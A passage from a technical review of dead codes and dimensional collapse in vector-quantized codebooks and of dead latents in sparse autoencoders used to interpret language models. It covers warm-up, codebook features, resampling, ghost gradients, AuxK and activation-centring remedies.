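| 1,024 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 74.2 |
| 1,024 | 5,000 | 100% | 7 | 61.7 |
| 1,024 | 40,000 | 100% | 19 | 61.3 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 |
| 16,384 | 5,000 | 100% | 7 | 51.4 |
| 16,384 | 40,000 | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 |
| 65,536 | 0 | 47.0% | 5 | 67.9 |
| 65,536 | 5,000 | 98.5% | 7 | 47.4 |
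| 65,536 | 40,000 | 97.0% | 18 | 43.9 |

Warm-up raised the effective dimension from 3–5 to 17–19 and cut rFID by 17–35%. These rFIDs are much higher than those in *NSVQ* because the training set was small, each image was encoded as only 64 codes, and the discriminator was never switched on. In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues used the full ImageNet data set and reported a similar rise in dimension, from 5 to 18, with 16,384 codes.

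The results for 1,024 and 16,384 codes are the clearest evidence that something other than dead codes limits quality, because utilization was already almost 100% without warm-up. Warm-up also increased the benefit of a larger codebook. Going from 1,024 to 65,536 codes lowered rFID by 9% without warm-up and by 28% after 40,000 warm-up steps.

Higher effective dimension is not the cause of all the improvement in rFID. After 5,000 warm-up steps, the codebooks had an effective dimension of only 7, but most of the reduction in rFID had already occurred. At 1,024 codes, going from 7 to 19 dimensions changed rFID by only 0.4. Removing the commitment loss while still replacing dead codes raised the effective dimension at that size from 3 to 22, but rFID worsened from 74.2 to 78.0.

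The water-level calculation can also help decide when to add the quantizer. At each warm-up checkpoint, Zhao and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the encoder's outputs and counted how many lay above the water level. This count exceeded the final dimension of the trained codebook in all 24 combinations of warm-up length and codebook size, so it served as an upper limit. They recommend stopping the warm-up when the effective dimension of the outputs levels off, which took about 20,000 steps in their experiments.

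The audio results are more mixed. With 4,096 codes, where WavTokenizer already used its whole codebook, warm-up raised the effective dimension from 4 to 11 but lowered PESQ, a standard score of speech quality, from 2.34 to 2.28. Three of the other four measures also got slightly worse. The authors attribute these declines to surplus capacity, since four dimensions were enough for a codebook of that size.

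PESQ was 11% higher with warm-up at 8,192 codes and 14% higher at 16,384, but the networks without warm-up used only 16.9% and 8.4% of their codes. The replacement rules also differed. With 16,384 codes, each batch averaged about 1.1 outputs per code, barely above the baseline's replacement threshold of 1, while the warm-up run's threshold was 0.25. The baseline may have kept resetting useful codes, so dimensional collapse may not explain the whole difference. Each setting was run only once.

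*Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization* (2024) proposed first training without a quantizer, after finding that initializing the codebook with k-means could lead to collapse when the encoder was untrained. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) also recommends delaying quantization. However, *NSVQ*'s test with an already trained autoencoder shows that codes can still die after the quantizer is added, so delaying quantization doesn't replace the remedies for dead codes.

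### Are more dimensions always better?

*DimVQ* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) also traces dimensional collapse to the suppression of low-variance directions, but it acts on the codebook instead of the training schedule. It adds a penalty that encourages each codebook dimension to carry distinct information. The paper reports better reconstruction and better images from generative models that predict codes one after another.

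The team has released versions of SimVQ with 65,536 and 262,144 codes, trained with this penalty. SimVQ is a natural candidate for the penalty because all its code vectors pass through the same matrix. If the matrix suppresses a direction, every code loses that direction, though all the codes can stay in use. Zhu and colleagues found that the rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions it can produce, falls during training.

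A year earlier, however, *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* had reported that forcing a VQ-VAE to use more dimensions could make it perform worse. It recommends splitting the encoder's output into several low-dimensional parts, each with its own codebook.

The two findings may be compatible, because the best number of dimensions depends on the number of bits. If a codebook spread its bits evenly over m normally distributed directions of equal variance, the share of variance lost in each direction would be at least

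2^(−2 log₂ K / m)

For 1,024 codes, this is 3% with 4 directions and 48% with 19. A penalty that makes all directions equally strong can therefore leave too few bits for each one. Restoring a few weak directions while keeping the strong ones dominant takes far fewer bits, and a larger codebook has enough bits to restore more weak directions.

### Lookups with few dimensions by design

A factorized lookup in 8 dimensions has an effective dimension of at most 8, by design rather than through collapse. Zhu and colleagues object that such lookups reduce the model's capacity and do worse than a plain codebook when the plain codebook is small or mostly in use. This objection depends on the plain codebook using its extra dimensions. If a 256-dimensional codebook varies along only 3 to 5 directions, an 8-dimensional codebook that uses all of its dimensions has a higher effective dimension.

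The same reasoning helps explain the gain that *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* reports from using more codes and reducing their dimension from 64 to 16. If most of the 64 dimensions carried little variance, removing them would have lost little information.

The number of dimensions alone does not determine quality. In the *NSVQ* comparison, the method with 8 dimensions had a better rFID than those with 6 and 16. The better results of the 128-dimensional methods might come from a larger number of effective dimensions, but *NSVQ* does not report that number.

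Warm-up could change the best number of lookup dimensions. The sweeps that favoured 8 dimensions had no warm-up, so their encoders may never have developed more directions worth keeping. After a long warm-up, VQGAN's codebooks used 17 to 19 directions, and an 8-dimensional lookup would discard some of them. The loss might be small, since most of the gain in rFID came with only 7 dimensions. Both 8 and 16 dimensions are worth testing again when the two methods are combined.

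The vectors used in an 8-dimensional lookup can still collapse into fewer than 8 dimensions. The effective dimension should therefore be computed from these vectors and compared with 8, not with the size of the encoder's output. For a fixed grid, the vectors must be weighted by how often they are used, because the full grid spans every channel even if the encoder never varies one of them.

### An acceptance test

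The following checks run from cheap to expensive. The network should be frozen and code replacement switched off.

1. **Held-out utilization.** Count the codes selected on data that the network has not seen, with many more assignments than K ln K. The ImageNet validation set gives 12.8 million assignments at 256 codes per image, or 195 per code for a codebook of 65,536. If many codes are dead, fix that first, because they distort the effective dimension.

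2. **Perplexity.** Check how evenly the layer uses the living codes. In an extreme example from *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, a codebook with full utilization has a perplexity of only 1.02. A low value is not always a fault, however. Looking at what the most common codes represent usually shows whether they stand for something common, such as silence in speech, or cover many different things.

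3. **Effective dimension.** Compute it for the encoder's outputs and for the living code vectors, weighted by use, and compare both with the outputs of the same network trained without a quantizer. If the quantized network's outputs have far fewer dimensions, try warm-up. If only the code vectors do, the codebook is not following the outputs, or it has too few codes to describe the weaker directions.

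4. **Near-duplicate codes.** Find each code vector's nearest neighbour and compare the distance δ with the typical quantization error. If two equally used codes lie at the means of their outputs, merging them raises the mean squared error of those outputs by δ²/4. When δ is a fifth of the root-mean-square error, that is an increase of only 1%, so the second code adds almost nothing. This check matters most after rules that copy active codes. *NSVQ*'s rule, for example, adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to each copy, so the copies have to separate during later training.

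5. **Task loss against an unquantized model.** Train the same encoder and decoder without a quantizer, with the same losses and number of steps, and compare the two on held-out data. If warm-up was part of the training, continuing the warm-up run provides this model. A small gap means that the codebook is good enough for this network, even if an earlier check looked poor, and further improvement has to come from the encoder, the decoder or their losses. A large gap after four good results points to too few bits or to a decoder that has not adapted to the codes. The loss has to match the purpose of the codebook. If a generative model will predict the codes, a small version of that model should be part of the test, since reconstruction alone would have ranked SimVQ well above plain VQGAN.

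## Dead codes in transformers built to be read

None of the five checks tests whether a person can tell what a code stands for, so a codebook can pass them all and still be hard to read. Readability matters most when researchers put codebooks into a language model to study it. In the best-documented example, 93% of the codes were dead at the end of training. Some of these codes were surplus from the start, but in parts of the network several concepts had come to share one code.

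### Codebook features

Tamkin and colleagues call their method codebook features and apply it to transformers that are already trained. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the block add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues place a codebook after each attention head, each MLP block or both. At every token, the codebook does the following:

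1. Compute the cosine similarity between the incoming activation and every code vector.
2. Select the k most similar codes.
3. Add up their code vectors, at their stored lengths, and pass on the sum in place of the activation.

The team then fine-tunes the whole network on next-token prediction, with a codebook loss that keeps the selected vectors close to the activations. They omit the commitment loss because letting the extra loss act on the activations damaged the network. As in a VQ-VAE, unselected codes receive no gradient.

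The bottleneck reduces accuracy. With eight codes per attention head, a model with 410 million parameters correctly predicted 46.7% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. With codebooks, it was about as accurate as a model with 160 million parameters. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) also objects that the method changes the architecture, slows the model down and relies mainly on qualitative evidence of readability. The best numerical evidence of readability comes from an artificial task in which the concepts are known.

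### The finite-state machine

The task uses a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state leads to ten others with equal probability. The transformer receives only digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and it has to infer the states.

The network must distinguish two kinds of context. After the second digit of a state, it must encode which of the 100 states it is in. After the first digit of the next state, it must encode the previous state and the new digit, which occur in 686 combinations. An MLP block in this small network outputs only 128 numbers, too few to give each context its own neuron.

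Tamkin and colleagues found codes for both kinds of context. Codes detected single states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. They then counted dead codes in a four-layer version that selects one code at a time from each of 20 codebooks. Each codebook has 10,000 codes, and the table shows how many the network selected at least once.

| Layer | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | MLP block |
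|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 49 | 11 |
| 1 | 293 | 367 | 657 | 460 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 1,482 | 3,071 | 1,103 | 1,499 | 943 |
| 3 | 690 | 282 | 315 | 1,233 | 247 |

In total, 13,855 of 200,000 codes (7%) are dead. A small sample cannot explain this, since each codebook received 1.3 million assignments on the evaluation set, about 14 times K ln K.

The network was also much less accurate than the original. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were allowed by the machine, compared with 97% without codebooks. A shortage of codes doesn't obviously explain this, because the MLP codebooks in layers 1 and 2 each had more living codes than there were contexts (786). Selecting more codes at a time raised the figure, which reached 96% with 128 codes from codebooks of 20,000.

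### Do dead codes help training?

Tamkin and colleagues report that starting with too few codes gave worse accuracy than starting with too many, which suggested to them that dead codes have some role in training. A simpler explanation is that a larger random codebook puts more codes near the activations at the start, so the codes that stay in use come from a better set of candidates. A researcher could test this by deleting the dead codes partway through training. If the final accuracy stayed the same, the dead codes mattered only as initial candidates.

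Deleting dead codes after training doesn't change the model's output on any input that never selects them, because the lookup still selects the same codes. It would also shrink the search for similar codes. That search is one reason the codebook models generated text 35% to 69% more slowly than the originals.

K-means initialization gave no benefit, although it had raised accuracy by 7.7 points in Huh and colleagues' image classifier. One possible reason is that each codebook changes the input to all later ones, so a k-means fit to the original activations may be out of date as soon as the codebooks are switched on. K-means did better than random samples in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, which keeps the language model frozen and learns a codebook on stored activations. Language models acting as judges compared three ways of initializing the codebook.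 The two k-means versions won 58% and 63% of their comparisons, and random samples won 25%.

On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a few codes fired extremely often, much as a few words appear very often in ordinary text. Many others fired so rarely that a replacement rule could remove them.

### Codes the network never needed

The first MLP block used only 11 of its 10,000 codes because it had so few distinct inputs. In this architecture, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer receive the same input, and position information enters only through attention, so the first MLP block's input depends only on the current token. The ten digits give ten possible inputs, and the eleventh code probably belongs to a special token, such as one that marks the start of a sequence.

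The last MLP block is a harder case because it has only 247 living codes for 786 contexts, so some contexts must share a code. Tamkin and colleagues found that combinations of state and digit that share a code have much more similar next-token distributions than random pairs. They suggest that later layers stop identifying the state and start forming the prediction.

A rough count supports this. If 46 is the only state in the forties that can follow state 18, the digit after 1, 8, 4 must be 6. The prediction is the same for any other combination whose only continuation ends in 6. If each state's ten successors are different states chosen at random, about 60% of the combinations have a single continuation, and these require only ten different predictions, one for each digit. Combinations with two or three continuations also share predictions, so the 686 combinations require only about 100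 in total. At most 100 more are needed after the second digit of a state, one for each state.

The total of about 200 is close to the 247 living codes. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since the attention heads in the last layer also contribute to the prediction. But most of the sharing in this block probably does little harm to the network's performance.

### Telling spare codes from lost distinctions

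A low count of live codes can therefore mean that the network had nothing more to represent, or that it merged contexts it needed to keep apart.

Low code purity is a sign that a code merges different contexts. Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it activates on only one state, or on only one combination of state and digit. Purity was high in the first layer and declined in later ones. Purity should be read together with the number of codes used for each state, because 50 codes can all be pure even if they all represent the same state.

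To check whether a merger does harm, which purity cannot show, a researcher can compare the correct next-token distributions of the contexts that share a code. These distributions are known exactly in the finite-state task. For ordinary text, the researcher can instead use the predictions of the original model, before it was fine-tuned with codebooks.

Interventions test what a code does in the network. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, and the next-token distribution shifted almost entirely to that of the new state. Changing a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, which suggests that several layers store the same information. A merger in one codebook may therefore be harmless if another codebook still separates the two states. To test a merger, the researcher can let the original activation bypass the codebook and see whether predictions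 for the merged contexts improve. If they do not, the evidence is weaker, because the rest of the network was trained on code vectors.

Interventions also need a control that uses another living code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* removes the direction of one code vector from a sentence's representation, then measures a small classifier's accuracy. When classifying news topics from activations of the language model RoBERTa, removing the code assigned to the most important word cut accuracy from about 73% to 10%, but removing another living code still cut it to 29%. The code vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so removing one also removes much of the others.

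Retraining with restarts is the most direct test, but it takes the most compute. As in the earlier test of replacement, two runs start from the same checkpoint and only one replaces dead codes. The table shows how to interpret all three tests.

| Test | Spare codes | Lost distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for contexts that share a code | Nearly the same | Clearly different |
| Letting the activation bypass the codebook | Little change | Better predictions |
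| Retraining with restarts | New codes die again or divide existing contexts, and the loss stays the same | New codes separate the merged contexts, and the loss falls |

Tamkin and colleagues report no run of the third kind. Such a run would be most useful for the second and third layers, where heads with similar roles have very different numbers of living codes.

### Bits and readable codes

If a codebook selects k of C codes and their order doesn't matter, it can transmit

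log₂ (C choose k)

bits per token. For 8 of 10,000 codes, this is 8 × 13.29 − log₂ 8! = 106.3 − 15.3, or 91 bits. If nine tenths of the codes die, 8 of the remaining 1,000 still carry about 64 bits. The codebook has lost 90% of its codes but only 29% of its capacity. The 20 codebooks in the finite-state model show the same pattern. With 7% of their codes alive, they could still transmit up to 167 of a possible 266 bits per token.

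For a person reading the codes, the loss is proportional to the share of codes that are dead. If only 1,000 of a codebook's 10,000 codes are in use, the reader has a tenth as many entries to label, regardless of how many bits combinations of those codes carry.

The network can make up for missing codes by combining others. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. They expect this to be limited, because selection by cosine similarity makes complicated combinations difficult to produce. But if it happens, code 1 has no meaning by itself, and a codebook of 1,000 codes has 499,500 pairs to check. The language-modelling loss might hardly change, so it might not reveal the problem.

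Sharing a code between concepts also hides the rare ones. Suppose a code represents a common concept in 95% of its uses and an unrelated one in the other 5%. A person who labels the code from 20 random examples has a 36% chance of seeing only the common concept. If the rare concept makes up only 1% of uses, the chance is 82%. The label then looks well supported, and people who rely on it will misread the code each time it represents the rare concept.

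### What forced use does to meaning

Forcing a layer to use its codes evenly can also reduce readability by splitting common features, as in the earlier example based on Zipf's law. The first MLP block in the finite-state model is a more extreme case, because its input for a given digit is always the same. Spreading ten digits evenly over 10,000 codes would give each digit about 1,000 codes, and the layer could only choose among them at random. Utilization and purity would both be 100%, even though the choice among a digit's codes would carry no information.

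*Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (2026) gives a measured example from the related task of turning text embeddings of catalogue items into short sequences of codes. The codes come from three codebooks of 256 codes each. A collision occurs when different items get the same sequence.

| Version | First-level codes alive | Effective number of first-level codes | Collisions |
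|---|---|---|---|
| Centred inputs | 22 | 20 | 1.9% |
| Lookup by cosine | 256 | 217 | 50% |
| Final version | 256 | 102 | 4.3% |

The version that used its first-level codes most evenly was by far the worst of the three at distinguishing items. Its codebooks were highly correlated, so the later codes largely repeated information from the first code. The version with only 22 live codes had the fewest collisions. Anyone reading a network with several codebooks should therefore check whether one code predicts another.

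*DES-JEPA* found a similar gap between code use and meaning in event sequences. Depending on the type of data, the model used 601 to 716 of its 768 codes, but guesses of the original event from its code were right only 2.5% to 12.7% of the time. According to the paper, high perplexity does not make each code decodable.

Codebook size involves the same tradeoff. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* argues that small codebooks make concepts share a vector, while large ones may split a concept across several. It tested sizes from 50 to 1,200 codes in one setting, RoBERTa on movie reviews. Removing a code hurt the classifier most at 400 codes, where accuracy fell to 6.1%, compared with 7.7% at 50 codes and 12.1% at 800. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the differences are small and the test doesn't directly measure sharing or fragmentation.

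### Later codebooks for language models

Most later work that aims at readability freezes the language model and learns a codebook on its stored activations. This answers Tamkin and colleagues' own objection that fine-tuning produces a new network, which the codes then describe instead of the original. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) draws the same contrast and tests its own discrete states, extracted after training, against known dynamics. Freezing the model also keeps its activations from drifting, although the outputs of a trainable encoder in front of the codebook can still shift.

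*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* provides the most direct evidence of readability. It measures label purity, the share of a code's tokens that come from texts with the code's most common label. On the two binary tasks, average purity was 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.50 for random assignment. The word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative film review and to another in a positive one. Label purity is a coarse measure because a code can appear only in positive reviews and still cover many unrelated concepts.

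In the same paper, 14 people guessed the model's verdict on 19 film reviews from the words assigned to a single code. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for groups of words from a clustering method. Guessing the predicted sentiment from a code's words is easier than naming the concept the code represents.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, learn a codebook on the last layer of a frozen model. They start the code vectors far apart from each other. When a code has gone unused for a set period, they move it to one of the encoder outputs that the current codebook represents worst. Some of those outputs may be oddities that no reader would recognise as a concept.

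Their results also show that concepts with more influence on the model can be less readable. For Llama 2 on news topics, removing the codebook's concepts changed the model's confidence by 0.028, compared with 0.010 for concepts from k-means. But the language models that judged the explanations strongly preferred k-means, giving it an average rank of 1.19, against 2.08 for the codebook. The codebook had the best average rank in five of the nine settings compared.

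*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also works with a frozen model and uses codes to study how far ahead the model plans. The paper combines resets of dead codes with an entropy term and a penalty on similar code vectors. The penalty keeps the vectors apart, but two of them can still represent parts of the same concept.

Researchers have also started using codebooks inside language models again, mainly to improve performance. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) train models to predict a "concept" that covers the next four tokens. They split each concept vector into as many segments as the model has attention heads and give each segment a codebook of 64 codes. To prevent collapse, they pass the code vectors through a shared two-layer network, an idea taken from SimVQ. In GPT-2 models of three sizes,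 average accuracy on nine tasks rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

Even if every code were used, these codebooks would not be easy to read. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 heads, so its 768 codes are split into 12 segments of 64 and can form 64¹² combinations. The predicted concept is also a weighted mixture of all 64 codes in each segment, so a reader has to interpret 12 mixtures instead of 12 codes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) keeps both the segments and the weighted mixtures.

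*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) renders written reasoning as images and compresses them into codes that serve as a language model's reasoning steps. Clustering sets the initial code vectors to prevent early collapse. During codebook training, a decoder learns to turn the codes back into text, which tests whether they are readable. If two different steps had the same sequence of codes, the decoder could not recover both. But the decoder takes the whole sequence as input and can often use the surrounding codes to resolve an ambiguous one, so accurate text doesn't prove that each code has its own meaning.

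## Dead codes compared with dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative to codebooks for interpreting a model, and their latents can die too. Comparing the two helps separate the reasons codes and latents die, because a sparse autoencoder normally trains on activations from a model whose weights are fixed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Its units are latents. Latent i has a vector w_i that detects a pattern, a vector d_i that it adds to the output, and a bias b_i. All latents share a bias vector b. The network computes

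p_i = w_i · (x − b) + b_i

f_i = max(p_i, 0)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

where p_i is the latent's pre-activation, f_i is its strength and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more latents than x has dimensions. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, the L1 penalty, which keeps most of them at zero. The TopK version keeps only the k largest strengths and needs no penalty.

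In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer this way, training a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on 8 billion activations from the transformer's 512 MLP neurons. They found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported a similar result.

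Suppose x is (2, 1), all biases are zero, and there are three latents. Each latent detects and adds with the same vector, which is (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (−1, 0) for the third. Their pre-activations are 2, 1 and −2, so their strengths are 2, 1 and 0, and the sum rebuilds x exactly. The third latent adds nothing, and the reconstruction loss sends no gradient to its detecting or adding vector. If the first coordinate of x always lies between 1.5 and 2.5, the third latent never fires, so it is dead.

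### Counting dead latents

The number of latents counted as dead depends on the length of the observation window, as it does for dead codes. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired in 12,500 training steps, or about 102 million activations. Anthropic later used a window of 2 million tokens for one of its methods, and OpenAI used 10 million. If a latent fires once per 10 million tokens on average and its firings are independent, it has an 82% chance of appearing dead over 2 million tokens, 37% over 10 million and less than 0.01% over 100 million.

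*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data. Many of the latents it counted as dead still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to be detected within its window.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them, at four points in training:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
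3. For each dead latent, draw one input with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length 1 and use it as the latent's output vector d_i.
5. Point the detecting vector w_i in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length for living latents, and set the bias b_i to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored averages for all the changed weights.

Step 3 strongly favours badly reconstructed inputs. It squares a loss that is already mostly a squared distance, so an input with twice the error distance is about 16 times as likely to be drawn, compared with 4 times under k-means++. The new latent fires weakly at first because its detecting vector is short. Even so, resampling caused loss spikes, and doing it too often made training diverge. Unlike a relocated code, a revived latent adds its vector to the output on every input where it fires, including inputs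 that the other latents had already reconstructed well.

After training, 168 of the 4,096 latents (4.1%) did not fire on any of 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million examples.

Resampling worked less well in larger autoencoders. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton reported that even with resampling, more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could easily die. They proposed ghost gradients, an extra loss that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. The method runs the dead latents again with exp(p_i) in place of max(p_i, 0), where p_i is the pre-activation, so that negative pre-activations also get a gradient. It scales their combined output to half the length of the error, computes a loss from the mismatch between the two, and rescales this loss to the size of the ordinary loss.

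Ghost gradients left few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the compute. They therefore gave about as many live latents per unit of compute as resampling did when it left half the latents dead. The exponential also gives most of the gradient to latents that are close to activating. A latent with a pre-activation of −1 gets about 8,100 times the weight of one at −10, much as soft assignments favour nearby codes.

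Ghost gradients did not stay in use for long. In a later post on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. By the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), other changes to training had removed the benefit of several earlier additions. The January post now has a note that the team's views on ghost gradients have changed.

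### Tied initialization and the auxiliary loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI combined two remedies for dead latents in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The first is to initialize each latent's detecting vector parallel to its output vector. When the latent fires, it then adds something similar to what it detected, so it probably reduces the reconstruction error from the start. If the two vectors were random and unrelated, the output would be close to noise, and training would tend to suppress the latent.

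The second remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK. At each step:

1. Mark as dead every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error of the main reconstruction, x − x̂.
3. Rebuild that error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
4. Add the squared difference between the error and this second reconstruction to the loss, typically with a weight of 1/32.

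AuxK adds about 10% to the compute. Without either remedy, up to 90% of the roughly 2 million latents in a GPT-2 autoencoder died. With both, 7% died in a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues in which 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. The GPT-4 autoencoder was smaller but had more live latents, about 15 million, although the two were trained on different language models.

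AuxK can be slow to revive dead latents, or fail to revive them all, when only a few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), revival took much longer in sparser autoencoders, and some never came to use all their latents. *SynthSAEBench* also found more dead latents at its sparsest settings, even with an auxiliary loss.

A recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) is meant to prevent latents from dying instead. It sets the biases from data so that each of the m latents initially fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, which is 1% for a million latents. A small penalty then pushes silent latents towards firing. The printed formula for the penalty uses the latent's strength f_i, which stays at zero while the latent is silent, so it would give the detecting vector no gradient. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that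 the formula should use the pre-activation p_i.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) give the most detailed recent explanation of dead latents in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained identical autoencoders on different models and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

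Their explanation begins by splitting a latent's initial pre-activation, before any bias has been learned, into two parts:

p_i = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The first part is the same for every input, and only the second responds to content. If μ is large, the first part decides whether the latent fires. The third latent in the example died this way, because the first coordinate averaged 2 and varied by only 0.5 on either side.

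Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly initialized latents, they derive the share whose pre-activation is negative on every input:

Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when the count covers 100,000 samples. Under TopK, a latent must also rank among the k largest of n at least once, so the total dead share is higher, roughly

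Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42, which gives:

| γ | Never positive | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were dead at initialization. ESM3's middle layer has a γ of about 8, and 83% of its latents were dead, fewer than the formula predicts. The formula assumes normally distributed activations, so it can count a latent as dead even though occasional extreme values make it fire. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second.

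The remedy is to start the shared bias b at the centre of the activations. In the example, setting b's first coordinate to 2 leaves values between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first latent fires on the positive values and the third on the negative ones. Centring cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

Training can also find this bias, but slowly, because the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move the bias. At a γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK doesn't help latents whose values are always negative, because it sets negative values to zero before reconstructing the error.

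Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both started b at the centre of their data and still had dead latents, so a large average is not the only cause. Low effective dimension is another cause. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialization even after centring. Rescaling the components to equal variance eliminated these dead latents. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found a strong correlation between low effective dimension and dead latents in a public collection of autoencoders. Its method initializes latents within the directions that the activations use.

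### The two failures side by side

| | Codebook | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What selects a unit | It is the nearest code, or among the k most similar | Its pre-activation is positive and, under TopK, among the k largest |
| Strength | On or off | Graded |
| Gradient to losing units | None from the usual losses | None from the reconstruction loss or L1 penalty |
| Inputs during training | Move if the encoder is learning | Fixed |
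| Host model | Has to work with the selected codes | Runs unchanged |

Codes always compete for an input, but without TopK, a latent fires whenever its pre-activation is positive, regardless of the other latents. Other latents can still make it redundant during training, because they all contribute to the same sum.

Graded strengths let one latent represent a concept at different intensities, whereas a codebook needs several codes or a combination of them. They also make it harder to say how much a sparse autoencoder loses when a latent dies. A codebook's loss of nominal capacity can be calculated from the share of its codes still in use, but the remaining latents in a sparse autoencoder can adjust their strengths to compensate for dead ones. Simon and colleagues warn that this may make the remaining latents mix several concepts again, the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

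The last row matters most to someone interpreting the model. If codebook collapse merges two concepts, the model itself loses the distinction at that point. A dead latent doesn't harm the language model, which may still use a concept that the dictionary leaves out. The reader's account of the model is then incomplete, and the omissions can be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent autoencoder, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Dead latents probably explain only part of this increase, since just 7% of the latents were dead.

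### What frozen activations show about the cause

The language model's weights do not change while the autoencoder trains, so a given token in a given text always produces the same activation, and there is no equivalent of encoder drift. Latents still die, sometimes most of them, so units can die without drift. The experiments with separated disks and the empty cells in classical quantizer design had already shown this for codebooks on a small scale, and sparse autoencoders show it in dictionaries with millions of units.

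The results for AlphaFold3 and ESM3 also support the mismatch explanation of codebook collapse. A latent that points away from the average activation resembles a code vector outside the region of the encoder outputs. Neither gets a gradient of its own, and both can become active again only if something else changes. Latents that are always negative depend on a change in the shared bias, and when Simon and colleagues froze that bias, those latents never recovered. Huh and colleagues apply a shared shift to all the vectors in a codebook, which plays a similar role.

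However, latents still change during training when their inputs are fixed. In the same experiments, the strengths of living latents fell early in training, which let some losing latents into the top k but pushed some living ones permanently below zero. Bricken and colleagues also link dead latents to high learning rates and small batches, which are risk factors for codebooks too. A high learning rate can therefore kill units even when their inputs don't drift.

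None of this shows that drift is unimportant when a codebook trains with its encoder. *NSVQ*'s learning-rate test and the sudden losses in ResNet18 remain better evidence for that case. A researcher could train two codebooks from the same checkpoint and starting positions, one on stored encoder outputs from that checkpoint and one with the encoder still learning. The difference in dead codes would estimate how much drift adds.

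### Which remedies carry over

Initialising from data helps prevent both dead codes and dead latents. Centring the activations, like placing code vectors by k-means, corrects a mismatch between the initial vectors and the position of the data. Starting latents in directions that the activations use keeps them out of empty parts of the space. Codes and latents can still die later in training with these methods.

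Resampling dead latents in a sparse autoencoder closely resembles replacing dead codes in a codebook. Resampling favors inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Choosing replacement codes the same way should help codebooks cover regions that uniform sampling misses, but it carries the same risk of picking outliers.

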